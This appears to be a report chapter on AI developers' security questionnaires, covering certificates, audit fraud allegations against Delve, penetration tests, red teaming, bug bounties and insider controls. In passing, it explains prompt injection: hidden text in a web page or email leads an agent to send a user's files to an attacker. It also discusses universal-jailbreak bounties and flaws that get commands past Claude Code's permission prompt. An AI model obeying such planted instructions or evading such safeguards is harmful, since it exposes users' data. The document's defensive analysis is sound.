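The best reason to ask about certificates is that a certificate means an outsider has looked at the company's security, whereas a count of security staff comes from the company alone. The outsider is named and has a reputation to lose, so a customer who relies on a bad audit at least knows whom to pursue. One audit can also serve hundreds of customers, few of whom could afford to inspect the company themselves.

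A certificate is good evidence of security only if the outside assessor examined the right systems and was willing to fail a company that deserved it. A "yes" on a questionnaire doesn't show that either condition was met.

### Ten items on the 2024 form

The Future of Life Institute listed ten certificates, reports and frameworks in questions 2 and 11 of its 2024 survey. Zhipu AI claimed one of them and x.AI claimed none.

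| Item | What it is | Zhipu AI | x.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | Certificate | Yes | No |
| SOC 2 Type 1, SOC 2 Type 2, SOC 3 | Three kinds of auditor's report | No to all | No to all |
| HIPAA | US law on health data | No | No |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework, Tiers 3 and 4 | Two levels in a framework from the US standards agency | No to both | No to both |
| NIST Secure Software Development Framework | Another framework from the same agency | No | No |
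| OpenSSF SLSA, Build Levels 2 and 3 | Two levels in an open-source group's scheme for building software | No to both | No to both |

In question 2, the institute asked whether each firm had "achieved compliance certification" with the first five items. The phrase suits ISO 27001 but not the others. SOC 2 reports evaluate a company's internal controls over security, availability and privacy, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *The Delve Scandal*. The auditor's opinion can be unfavourable, so having a report does not prove that a company passed.

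HIPAA is a law, so it is even further from being a certificate. A company could answer "yes" because it paid someone to check that it complies, or simply because it believes that it does. The two "no" answers also have little to do with theft, because a developer that handles no health records has no reason to care about HIPAA, however well it guards its models.

Question 11 asked which frameworks a company had "implemented", so a yes would have been the company's own judgment, with no outside examiner. The choice of levels is also a problem, because a company just short of Tier 3 and one that has never read the NIST framework would both answer no to Tiers 3 and 4. A company at Tier 4 might tick one row or both, depending on whether the respondent thinks Tier 4 includes Tier 3.

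x.AI's first five noes may partly reflect the strict wording, which covered *all* products that use frontier AI. A company may also be well defended and have no customers who demand the paperwork. Question 11 has no such condition about products, but the respondent would have found it harder to answer. Companies advertise their certificates, and an adviser could find out about them in a minute. Whether the engineers follow a framework for secure software development is something an adviser might never learn.

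Zhipu's single yes is hard to interpret. In the comments box, the company wrote that it had "passed the Level 3 certification for security", and that its work covered physical, personnel, system and application security. It did not name the scheme or the certifier. Two items on the form have a level or tier 3, but Zhipu answered no to both. The certification was most likely from a Chinese scheme, since the institute did not list any. If so, Zhipu may have had a certificate that mattered a good deal in its home market but did not count as a yes on the form.

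The same comment describes Zhipu setting up its security organisation "in accordance with the requirements of ISO27001", which is weaker than "passed". A company can follow a standard without being certified, and a respondent who confused the two would have ticked the same box as a certified company. The difference in wording may also come from translation. The institute could have settled the matter by asking for the certifier's name and the certificate number.

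Google DeepMind sent the institute links instead of filling in the form, and said that some of them dealt with things the institute had asked about, "like ISO standards and bug bounties". A reader may well learn more from the links than from a ticked box, but has to work out which of Google's many products and units each statement covers.

### Which systems the auditor saw

The phrase "all products" leaves out everything a developer doesn't sell, including training machines and unreleased models. A developer with a certificate for every service it sells could truthfully answer yes, even if no auditor had ever seen the computers that store its newest weights.

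Customers want assurance about the service they are buying, so a company that pays for an audit has good reason to start with that service. Suppose the audit covers a paid chat service, including customer accounts, stored conversations and the servers that run the model. The developer may keep other copies of the same weights on its training machines and in researchers' storage, outside the audit's scope. Since a thief needs only one copy, they will go for whichever is easiest to steal.

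Such an audit could reassure a customer of the chat service, but not someone worried about theft of the weights. Neither can tell from a yes/no grid what the auditor examined.

Mondaq recommends that customers first ask whether an audit covers the systems they depend on. They should also ask when the testing was done and what has changed since, such as new infrastructure, a new security team or new suppliers. These questions matter more for an AI developer than for, say, a payroll firm, because an AI developer may add a data centre and several models before the next audit.

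Outsiders often can't look up what a certificate covers. LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to AI models, described itself on its website as certified for SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. Customers on its enterprise plan could request the reports, according to TechInformed. The public could therefore see the names of the standards but not the scope. A questionnaire can avoid this problem by asking only for the scope. A developer could name the auditor, the systems covered and the dates, and say whether those systems include the ones that hold unreleased weights, without disclosing any security weaknesses.

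Readers should also check that a certificate is about security. The ISO 42001 certificate in Anthropic's registry entry, for example, does not replace an audit of how the company protects its weights.

### A seal that untrustworthy sites were likelier to have

Even with the right scope, a certificate is evidence that a company is well run only if well-run companies get it more often than badly run ones. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), Benjamin Edelman of Harvard Business School tested this for privacy seals, the logos that websites displayed in the 2000s to reassure visitors. He found that sites with the best-known seal, TRUSTe, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

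A site that plans to flood its visitors with junk mail gains more from a reassuring logo than a site that people already trust, so it has more reason to apply. If the certifier doesn't turn such applicants away, they end up over-represented among the certified, which economists call adverse selection.

Edelman studied about half a million of the most popular websites, using traffic data from a large American internet provider. He compared the membership lists of TRUSTe and a stricter rival, BBBOnLine, with ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites automatically. SiteAdvisor's software gave each web form its own email address and counted the messages each address received. It also installed the programs that sites offered, each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware.

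| Group | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

The likelihood ratios in the earlier examples were invented, but these figures give a real one. About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.45. A visitor to one of these sites should have put the chance that it was trustworthy at 97.5% before seeing the seal and 94.6% after.

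TRUSTe's members tended to run complicated sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test, so Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites that offered downloads or had email sign-up forms. The seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness, although the estimate was smaller and less certain.

The reason probably lies in how TRUSTe worked. It awarded its seal mainly on the basis of applicants' self-assessments. Its income came from the sites it certified, which paid up to $7,999 a year. It reported withdrawing only two certificates in ten years. Between January 2003 and the time of the study, it received 3,416 complaints and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004, after user complaints, it investigated Gratis Internet and found nothing wrong. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary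 to its privacy policy.

Edelman argues that sites keep paying for such a seal because some visitors learn slowly and others trust any logo they see. A site's owner can measure the seal's effect by showing it to only some visitors. Security questionnaires may create a similar demand. If a form has one box for "SOC 2", a company gets the same credit for a superficial audit as for a thorough one, so a company that only wants to tick the box has an incentive to buy the cheapest and fastest audit.

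The seal also seems to have become less reliable as more sites joined. By Edelman's count, none of TRUSTe's 28 members was untrustworthy in January 1998, but 1.8% of 1,467 were in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 were in January 2006. However, nobody had tested the early members at the time, so he judged them by their later behaviour. A site that was honest when it joined but later turned bad therefore counts as untrustworthy from the start.

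### How far the study carries over

Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and a company that rates websites benefits from evidence that rival seals are worthless. SiteAdvisor's tests also measured things TRUSTe had never promised. TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send, so a member could send visitors excessive email and still deserve the seal. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. Buyers make a similar mistake when they treat an audit of one product as proof that the whole company is secure.

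TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the findings. It said that 12% of applicants failed on average, and that every site that passed had to change its policies, practices or website before getting the seal.

This may be true without contradicting Edelman. If applicants start out much worse than the average site, the certifier can make each of them a little better and they can still be worse than average when they receive their seals. Similarly, preparing for an ISO 27001 audit could benefit an AI developer by making it more secure. But the certificate could still be poor evidence that the developer is more secure than its competitors, which is what someone comparing questionnaires wants to know.

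BBBOnLine had some three dozen rules about privacy policies and practices, and it required members to have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its seal had a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 in favor of a site being good. Three of the 287 sites with the seal were bad, compared with about seven expected at the rate for sites without it. These numbers are small, and the difference was not statistically significant. When Edelman looked only at complex sites, the estimate for BBBOnLine was negative, but also not significant. The evidence that a lax seal misled people is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a strict one helped.

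Strictness also kept BBBOnLine small. It had a backlog of applicants, reported issuing only 631 privacy certificates, and later closed the programme to new applicants. Mitch and colleagues expect a similar tension in one of their proposals for AI developers, a voluntary certification run by the industry. Developers would undergo an outside audit, and a committee would review the result before listing it in a public registry. The scheme could expose or expel companies that fell short. But developers could stay out, so its requirements would probably have to be lenient enough to attract them, and Mitch and colleagues rate the security it would achieve as "medium-low".

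Edelman's ratio of 0.45 is not an estimate for ISO 27001 or SOC 2, because the privacy seals of twenty years ago differ from today's security audits. An auditor who spends weeks with a company's records should catch more than a certifier who mostly reads forms. Among large AI developers, the more likely problem is that business customers demand certificates from all of them. If every serious supplier has one, whether its security is good or bad, the likelihood ratio for a yes is close to 1, and only a missing certificate is informative.

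### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up, of helping its customers obtain fake security credentials. Delve sells software that automates compliance with security standards. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and its valuation reached $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). The writer, who uses the name DeepDelver and claims to be a former customer, alleged that Delve skipped major requirements and used auditors who were American in name only.

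Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* lists further allegations that Delve generated identical audit reports, made up evidence of security controls and passed certification work to unaccredited firms abroad. Several customers, including Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced they were moving to competitors. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory.

Delve denies the allegations. On 20 March it said that independent licensed auditors, not Delve, carry out the audits and issue the reports, and that customers can choose an auditor from its network or bring their own, TechInformed reported. Delve said the wording was similar because of templates, which it called standard in the industry. In a video on 3 April, its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, said the evidence suggested that an attacker had bought the service under false pretences, taken internal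 data and started a smear campaign. He also admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", according to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. The company promised a new network of auditors, and free repeat audits and penetration tests for all customers.

The allegations remain unproven, and some of the evidence is weaker than it sounds. Companies that buy the same policy templates will describe their controls in similar words. Identical findings would be harder to explain. Mondaq suggests that a report of "zero incidents" should arouse curiosity if dozens or hundreds of organisations all have one. The promise of free audits is also weak evidence of fraud, because customers would need new reports whether the old ones were fraudulent or had only lost credibility.

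Even if Kaushik's account of the accuser is correct, documents obtained by deception can still be genuine. Delve complained of "cherry-picked screenshots" and data taken out of context, as well as fabricated claims, which suggests at least some of the material is real.

Delve's strongest defence is that outside auditors signed the reports. If they did so independently, the reports are as reliable as those auditors' work. But an auditor in Delve's network presumably gets customers through Delve, and a reputation for failing companies in audits would drive customers away. TRUSTe had the same problem, since the sites it certified paid it directly.

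If the allegations are true, they undermine an assumption behind questionnaires, that a false answer comes from a liar or from someone who doesn't know the company well. A customer with a fake SOC 2 report could read it, answer yes in good faith and be wrong. Some of Delve's customers process American patients' health data and could have broken federal law while believing they were complying. The Tech puts the maximum penalty at ten years in prison.

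TechCrunch reported on 26 March that Delve had handled LiteLLM's earlier certification. Four days later, LiteLLM announced that it would seek new SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. The announcement didn't mention Delve. Anyone who had accepted LiteLLM's "yes" in February had reason to ask again in April, though these events don't show that the old reports were unsound.

Bad auditors also make good auditors' reports less useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest auditors pass 80% of well-secured companies and 20% of poorly secured ones. If a company has an even chance of being well secured, a favourable report raises that chance to 80%. Now suppose that half of the poorly secured companies that failed go to an auditor who passes everyone, and that none of the well-secured companies that failed do the same. Then 60% of poorly secured companies have a favourable report, and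 such a report raises the chance to only 57%. A reader can recover the lost information only by finding out which auditor signed the report.

In its reply, Delve defended its software by pointing out that even its accuser acknowledged that the software had automated 70% of a security questionnaire. This surely saves time, but answers that software drafts from a company's policies will describe what the policies require, whether or not anyone follows them. Such software can also give the same mistaken answer to every customer who asks.

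### Why an outside look still counts

Mondaq doubts that the practices alleged at Delve are the norm and considers SOC reports valuable when auditors do them properly. Even TRUSTe said it turned away about one applicant in eight, a check that self-assessments lack.

Certifiers can be less accountable for their certificates than they first appear. TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its certificates, and BBBOnLine disclaimed liability for its listings. Edelman proposed that careless certifiers should have to pay for their worst mistakes, but noted that attempts to hold auditing firms liable for errors had mixed results.

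An audit reliably produces a report. It names an auditor, a period and a set of systems, which a suspicious customer can check and a journalist can compare with another company's report. DeepDelver could accuse Delve of issuing identical reports only because there were reports to compare. x.AI's zero, Zhipu's 50 and Zhipu's "yes" to ISO 27001 came with no such details to check or compare.

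## Questions about penetration tests, red teaming and bug bounties

A penetration test also produces a report that somebody could check, but the forms sent to AI developers seldom mention that report. It usually lists the systems the customer let the testers attack, the weaknesses they found, how serious each one is and how to repair it. A careful customer pays the testers to retest the repairs.

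Infrastructure red teaming produces an account of how the attackers got in, how far they went, and whether and when the defenders noticed. A bug bounty produces a stream of reports from people outside the company. The company has to check each report, fix the flaw and pay the reporter.

The Future of Life Institute asked about penetration tests, red teaming and bug bounties in questions 3 to 5 of its 2024 survey. The questions were mostly about cost, effort and speed.

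| Activity | What the institute asked for | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration tests by outsiders | Budget, frequency | Which systems the testers attacked, what they found, what the company repaired |
| Internal red teaming | Number of people, workweeks | The goal of the attack, whether it succeeded, whether anyone noticed |
| Bug bounty | Web address, time until reward | Number of genuine flaws, time until repair |

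Two developers that each pay for four penetration tests a year would enter the same figures in question 3, even if the tests had very different results. Testers at one might find a few out-of-date programs, while testers at the other might copy the model weights on the second day through a vulnerability that nobody fixes afterwards.

The institute had a good reason not to ask for findings, because a public list of unrepaired weaknesses would be very useful to attackers. But it could have asked what share of the serious findings from 2023 the company had repaired by the end of the year, since that number would be of little use to an attacker.

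### Four tests for 200,000 RMB

Zhipu's answers to questions 3 to 5 are the only ones in the published table. x.AI appears to have left all eight boxes empty. Its respondent wrote 0 for security staff, so embarrassment probably wasn't the reason. x.AI may have run no tests, or the respondent may not have known of any.

Zhipu reported a 2023 budget of 200,000 RMB (about $28,000) for outside penetration tests, with one test every quarter. That comes to 50,000 RMB (about $7,000) per test.

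US federal cyber employees in GAO's review cost an average of about $145,000 a year, or about $630 a day over 230 working days. At that rate, $7,000 pays for 11 days of one person's work. This estimate is rough because a testing firm charges more than its staff cost, while Chinese salaries are lower than American ones. The real number of days could easily be half or double. Even 22 days is probably too short for a thorough attack on everything a developer uses to build and run its models, which is what question 3 covers, but it could be enough for a good look at one application.

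Four short tests can be as good as one long one, because AI developers change their systems quickly and testers who return every quarter can catch mistakes in systems that didn't exist three months earlier. But testers with only a week or two tend to find the easy weaknesses and leave before they find the hard ones.

The institute also asked for the budget for physical penetration tests, in which testers try to get into the building, for example by following an employee through a door. Zhipu entered 200,000 RMB again. It may have had two separate, equal budgets. The second sum may instead be part of the first, but that would leave nothing for network tests, which is hard to believe. Or the respondent may have entered one budget twice, because the same tests covered both or because "physical" suggested physical servers. If Zhipu did run four tests in 2023, the average network test cost at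 most 50,000 RMB on any of these readings.

Question 4 has a similar problem. If the "4weeks" that Zhipu entered for its five-person team is a combined total, as the institute requested, each person spent an average of only four working days on tests that year. If it means that five people each worked for four weeks, the total is 20 workweeks. A box labelled "total person-days" would have prevented the ambiguity.

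Like x.AI's zero, these modest numbers are easier to believe than impressive ones would have been.

By late 2026, developers were announcing tests without giving figures. OpenAI named Cathedral as the firm that would help attack its infrastructure, which is more than an answer to question 3 would have revealed. The public still doesn't know which systems the exercise covers, how long it lasts or what it has found. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* quotes Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, as saying OpenAI was "setting an important example", but his company is OpenAI's partner and his praise doesn't show what the testing found.

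Answers to Question 4 would also omit work done with AI tools, as a count of security staff does. OpenAI's engineers now use the company's models to find and reproduce flaws and test the fixes, an effort OpenAI calls its Defense Factory, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

### Red teaming: the network or the model?

The two meanings of "red teaming" confuse both the people who write questionnaires and the people who answer them. In 2024, three companies sent the institute links instead of filling in its form. Meta promised material on its "approach to red-teaming, safety, cyber security and open source". Its main link on cybersecurity was to a paper on testing the cybersecurity risks and capabilities of language models, meaning whether a model could help an attacker. That has little to do with how well Meta protects its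 own servers. Anthropic separated the subjects, sending one link under "Security" and two under "Red teaming", both of the latter about attempts to make models misbehave.

The term "cybersecurity" is equally ambiguous. In the grading sheets for its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute lists the outside testers of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with Irregular and the British and American government institutes under "cybersecurity". All three tested the model before its release, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that they had tested OpenAI's network.

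The OECD has tried to define red teaming in version 2 of the G7 form. Question 2 covers how a company identifies "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse" over the whole life of an AI system. One of its checkboxes is "Internal red teaming", which a footnote defines as imitating an adversary's attack on "an enterprise's security posture". By that definition, a company that spends months trying to make its chatbot explain how to build a weapon, but never attacks its own network, should leave the box empty.

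Few respondents will read it that way, because the rest of the form suggests that models are what is being tested. The next box is for red teaming by independent third parties. It has no footnote, and its follow-up question is whether a national AI safety or security institute took part. Those institutes are best known for testing models. Question 11B gives red teaming as an example of "security testing focused on AI-specific risks", and question 15A lists it among safety assessments before a model's release.

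Two honest companies could therefore tick "Internal red teaming" for completely different work, and a third could leave it blank after reading the footnote. The testing and security boxes in questions 2, 8, 11 and 12 don't mention penetration tests by name, so a developer that pays for them every quarter has to decide whether they belong under red teaming, adversarial testing or "Other".

A form could avoid most of this confusion by naming the target. It could ask separately "Did anyone try to break into the company's systems?" and "Did anyone try to make the company's models produce forbidden output?" instead of asking about "red teaming".

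### Bounties for two kinds of flaw

Bug bounties have changed in the same way. The institute's 2024 index had an indicator called "Bug bounties for model vulnerabilities", which by 2026 was titled "Bug Bounties for System Vulnerabilities". The definition mainly covers jailbreaks, manipulation and other flaws in how models behave, and explicitly puts less emphasis on ordinary software bugs, even though the new title suggests servers and login pages.

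The entries for individual companies mix the two. The institute describes a conventional security bounty under x.AI, which excludes model behaviour. Under OpenAI, it describes only a two-month contest to make GPT-5.5 answer dangerous questions about biology. It leaves out OpenAI's security bounty, which dates from April 2023, and the public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) had launched in March. Comparing the two companies on this indicator therefore means comparing a biology contest with a software security bounty.

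The index is inconsistent about Meta's bug bounties. In the summary, the institute praises Meta because its bounties "cover catastrophic risk factors", but in the grading sheet it describes the programme as restricted to privacy and security issues, such as extracting training data from a model.

Better titles would help, but some flaws belong to both kinds. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, such as a web page or an email. If the model is an agent with access to someone's files, it may follow the instructions and send the files to the attacker. The flaw is in the model's behaviour, and the result is ordinary data theft.

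Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, describe two ways to think about such cases. Some researchers consider AI flaws a separate class because they arise from rules a model inferred from data, not from code somebody wrote. Others look only at the outcome, so if a command leaks sensitive data, it makes no difference to them whether the attacker fooled a database or a language model. Developers who take the second view have less reason to write special rules for AI flaws.

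### What 264 AI vendors accept

Piao and colleagues studied what AI companies promise people who report flaws. They took 264 companies from product lists by Gartner, a market research firm, in nine categories, from model providers to data science platforms. For each company, they looked for a published policy on its website, on the main bounty platforms and through search engines.

They found 168 policies or contact addresses. About 40% of the companies offered money for reports. About 16% published rules for reporting flaws but paid nothing, and 21 companies, or 8%, gave only an address or a similar channel. The remaining 36% had no public channel.

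A yes/no question about bug bounties would group companies that run unpaid programmes with companies that have no programme, although unpaid programmes can bring in useful reports. The OECD's form is better here because it has separate boxes for paid rewards and for unpaid programmes with legal protection.

Among model providers, only 8% had no way to report a flaw. Nearly all the developers that receive most safety questionnaires can therefore say "we accept reports from outsiders", so that answer hardly distinguishes them. Zhipu gave the more surprising answer in 2024, when it entered "no" in all three boxes of question 5, and the institute still found no public bounty there in 2026. It found none at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral either, though a search for bounties on model behaviour could miss a security programme, particularly one that a parent company runs.

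Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Piao and colleagues counted how often these policies accepted or rejected particular kinds of AI flaws.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
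| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Companies were most willing to accept reports of flaws that threaten their own property or their customers' data. In turning away other reports, Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who attempts it, and that preventing every jailbreak may be impossible. Other companies said that the behaviour was expected, or that nobody could reproduce it reliably. These arguments are reasonable for a security team with a limited budget, but most of the 320 real-world AI incidents that the researchers examined concerned harmful content, which many bounties don't cover.

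The counts are small, and having a policy doesn't prove that a company follows it. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers reported the same flaw to several companies that sold language software, got little response, and found that most model providers did not fix it at the time.

Policies also change quickly. Piao and colleagues recorded 205 changes at 46 companies, and more than half of the changes concerned what was in or out of scope. The first change they found was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Seven companies changed their AI rules in 2023, at least twenty in 2024, and more than fifteen in 2025 by August. A developer that answered "yes, we run a bug bounty" in 2024 may have quite different rules today.

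### The main developers' programmes in late 2026

OpenAI now has three bounties. The Security Bug Bounty covers software flaws in products such as ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and the API platform, through which other companies use its models. The Safety Bug Bounty covers dangers that may not count as security flaws. For example, it accepts reports of third-party text that hijacks a user's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI may move reports between the two programmes. According to SecurityWeek, the safety programme adds several rules to those of the security programme. Its top reward is $7,500, according to *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a summary by the news aggregator Briefly.

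OpenAI's third programme is private and pays for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeat a model's safeguards on a wide range of questions. It grew out of the contest in the institute's grading sheet, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which offered $25,000 for one prompt that would make the model answer five biology questions in a single product. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward.

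Anthropic divides its bounties in a similar way. Its security policy, dated 7 May 2026, covers "vulnerabilities in our infrastructure and code", and Anthropic directs people who find jailbreaks to a separate address. People must apply to join the jailbreak programme described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), and those accepted get free access to a copy of the latest model with its safeguards.

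The details for Google, Meta and x.AI in the table come from the institute's grading sheet, which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. x.AI's figures date from spring 2025. A dash marks a detail missing from the sources named here.

| Programme | What it covers | Top reward | Terms for researchers | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Software flaws in ChatGPT, Codex, API and other products | $100,000, or about $172,000 with bonuses | — | — |
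| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account controls; no jailbreaks | $7,500 (Briefly) | As for the security bounty, with additions | — |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement | — |
| Anthropic, security | Infrastructure and code; no jailbreaks | — | No legal action over good-faith research | Acknowledgement within three business days |
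| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biological threats | $35,000 | Non-disclosure agreement | — |
| Google, AI products | Security flaws and abuse, including actions by rogue agents | $20,000 | Researcher decides when to publish, with notice to Google | "Promptly" |
| Meta, AI | Privacy and security issues | $30,000 | Legal protection for good-faith research within the rules | — |
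| x.AI | Conventional security flaws; no model behaviour | $20,000 | Findings stay confidential until x.AI closes the report | About one day to assess, three weeks to resolve |

The institute's sheet and the companies' pages sometimes disagree. The institute describes Anthropic's bounties as private, although Anthropic's security policy was on HackerOne, which hosts bounty programmes, almost four weeks before the evidence period ended. It also calls OpenAI's biology contest public, although participants needed an invitation or a successful application and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Where the two conflict, the company's page is the better authority on the rules, since researchers have to follow what it says.

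Legal protection affects how many reports a company gets. Probing a company's servers without permission may be illegal, so sensible researchers look for a "safe harbour", a promise not to sue people who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in 18% of those that don't. Anthropic makes such a promise but has sole discretion to decide whether somebody acted in good faith. HackerOne has also written a safe harbour for AI research, because tests of AI systems often don't fit the older rules for software, which leaves researchers unsure whether they have permission. Without such promises, careful researchers may stay away, and the lack of reports may be mistaken for good security.

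### Why a bounty is easy to check

A company that runs a public bug bounty has to tell strangers how to report flaws, so "Do you run a public bug bounty?" is the easiest security question to check from outside. Many companies place a text file called security.txt at a standard address on their website. Anthropic's file lists a reporting form, a link to its disclosure policy and an expiry date of 31 December 2026. A reader can also search the bounty platforms HackerOne and Bugcrowd. The whole check takes a few minutes and requires no help from the company, whereas an outside penetration test may leave no public trace.

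A public policy also contains details that few respondents would volunteer on a form. Anthropic, for example, warns researchers that it is still working on a general fix for flaws that let commands get past the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent. It welcomes reports of them but expects to close many as duplicates.

A bounty's exclusions matter as much as its rewards. Anthropic's security bounty excludes physical break-ins, attacks that involve an insider, and social engineering, which means tricking employees. These exclusions are reasonable, because no company wants to pay strangers to break into its offices or deceive its staff. Researchers must also stop as soon as they have shown that a flaw exists, and they may not download data. A bounty with these rules can reveal a flaw, but it won't show whether an attacker could use that flaw to reach the model weights. The rules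 would also have excluded the recorder in OpenAI's conference room. A developer needs red teaming or penetration tests to cover those routes, and outsiders can't look up those tests.

Private bounties are much harder to check. Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak programme are allowed to say that it exists and that they take part, but they need permission to reveal any jailbreak, even after Anthropic has fixed it. An outsider can therefore confirm that the programme exists, but not its results.

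### What rewards and report counts can mean

OpenAI's security bug bounty began in April 2023. The day after the announcement, Fortune (2023) found that the program's Bugcrowd page listed 14 accepted flaws and an average payment of $1,287.50. Most rewards were between $200 and $300, but a few large ones, including one of $6,500, raised the average to about five times the typical reward.

Top rewards have risen steeply since then. OpenAI went from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, as TechRadar's *OpenAI is upping its bug bounty rewards as security worries rise* reported, and announced the $172,000 figure in November 2026. That figure is an example and not a payment that OpenAI has made. It starts from the highest base reward of $100,000. OpenAI multiplies this by 1.30 for a flaw in a new feature and by 1.15 for a good report, according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la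 scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, and adds a loyalty bonus for regular participants. The loyalty bonus must be another 1.15, because:

$$100{,}000 \times 1.30 \times 1.15 \times 1.15 = 171{,}925$$

The same bonuses probably explain OpenAI's other example. The reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577, according to Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT*. That is almost eight times as much, and nearly twice what Zhipu budgeted for a year of outside tests. But a $30,000 base reward with all three bonuses also comes to $51,577. A newcomer who reported such a flaw in an old feature, without a particularly good write-up, would get $30,000, less than five times the old amount.

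A company may raise its bug bounty rewards for several reasons. Google argued in 2024 that its products had become more secure and their flaws harder to find, so each flaw deserved more money. But a company may also pay more because it has had a bad year, or because its old rewards were too low to attract anyone. A serious flaw can also earn a small reward. Punto Informatico considers OpenAI's earlier rewards rather low compared with its competitors', and reports that Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats.

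Google has since raised its top reward for Android from $1 million to $1.5 million and cut the one for its Chrome browser, according to HotHardware's *Google Raises Top Android Bug Bounty to $1.5 Million*. Google said it wanted to focus on the greatest risks to users and on flaws that AI tools still struggle to find. The changes don't show that Android became less secure or Chrome more secure.

Rewards for jailbreaks are equally hard to interpret. Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, then raised this to $25,000, and the top reward is now $35,000. The reward may have grown because the safeguards became harder to beat, or because Anthropic worries more about what its newer models could reveal.

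The number of reports is no better as a measure of security, because it depends on two things that outsiders can't separate:

$$\text{expected reports} = \text{number of flaws} \times P(\text{someone finds and reports a given flaw})$$

Suppose one developer has 200 flaws and researchers report 10% of them, while another has 40 flaws and researchers report 50%. Each receives 20 genuine reports, even though the second developer has far fewer flaws and attracts better scrutiny. If the first developer doubled its rewards and attracted more researchers, it would receive more reports and look worse, even though it would be finding and repairing more of its flaws.

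Different counting rules also make comparison harder. Anthropic pays only for the first report of a flaw and pays one bounty for several flaws with the same cause. Another company might count every report separately. The total number of reports, including worthless ones, has become especially unreliable now that anyone can generate reports with a language model. Clubic reported that the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of unreliable reports, many of them AI-generated. Anthropic asks for a working demonstration with every report and may close theoretical AI-written reports without paying.

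Response times are more useful, provided that they measure how long the company takes to fix the flaw. Anthropic's three business days cover only the time until it acknowledges a report. x.AI's three weeks cover the time until it resolves the issue, which better indicates how long an attacker could exploit a known flaw. In 2024 the institute chose the time until the company evaluated and rewarded a report, but a company can pay a researcher months before it fixes the flaw.

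## Questions about guarding model weights and about insiders

Bug bounties exclude attacks by insiders, and companies rarely publish penetration test results. Outsiders therefore rely mainly on a developer's own statements to learn how it guards its model weights against its staff. Questions 6 to 9 of the Future of Life Institute's 2024 survey covered staff vetting, access to offices, approval of system changes, and how employees log in.

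### Two companies' answers

Zhipu AI reported guards, access logs, cameras and key cards at all its workplaces, and x.AI reported all four at some of its workplaces. Zhipu answered yes and x.AI answered no to question 8, on whether more than one person must approve every change to the systems that deploy the company's large models.

Question 9 listed five controls, and a yes meant the company had rolled out the control to all staff and enforced it. Zhipu answered yes for multifactor login and regular training. It answered no for password managers, physical security keys (small devices that staff use to log in) and software that checks whether staff install updates. x.AI answered no to all five.

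Zhipu's three "no" answers make its two "yes" answers more believable, because a company that only wanted to impress could have answered yes to every question. x.AI's "no" answers may partly reflect the strict wording of the questions, since "multifactor authentication on all platforms" would include even a website for ordering staff lunches.

x.AI's identical answers on guards, logs, cameras and key cards could describe one well-equipped headquarters, but the respondent may also have picked one answer and repeated it. The item on key cards is the hardest to answer, because it specifies "least privilege access", meaning that each card opens only the doors its holder needs. An adviser who goes to meetings would probably not know that.

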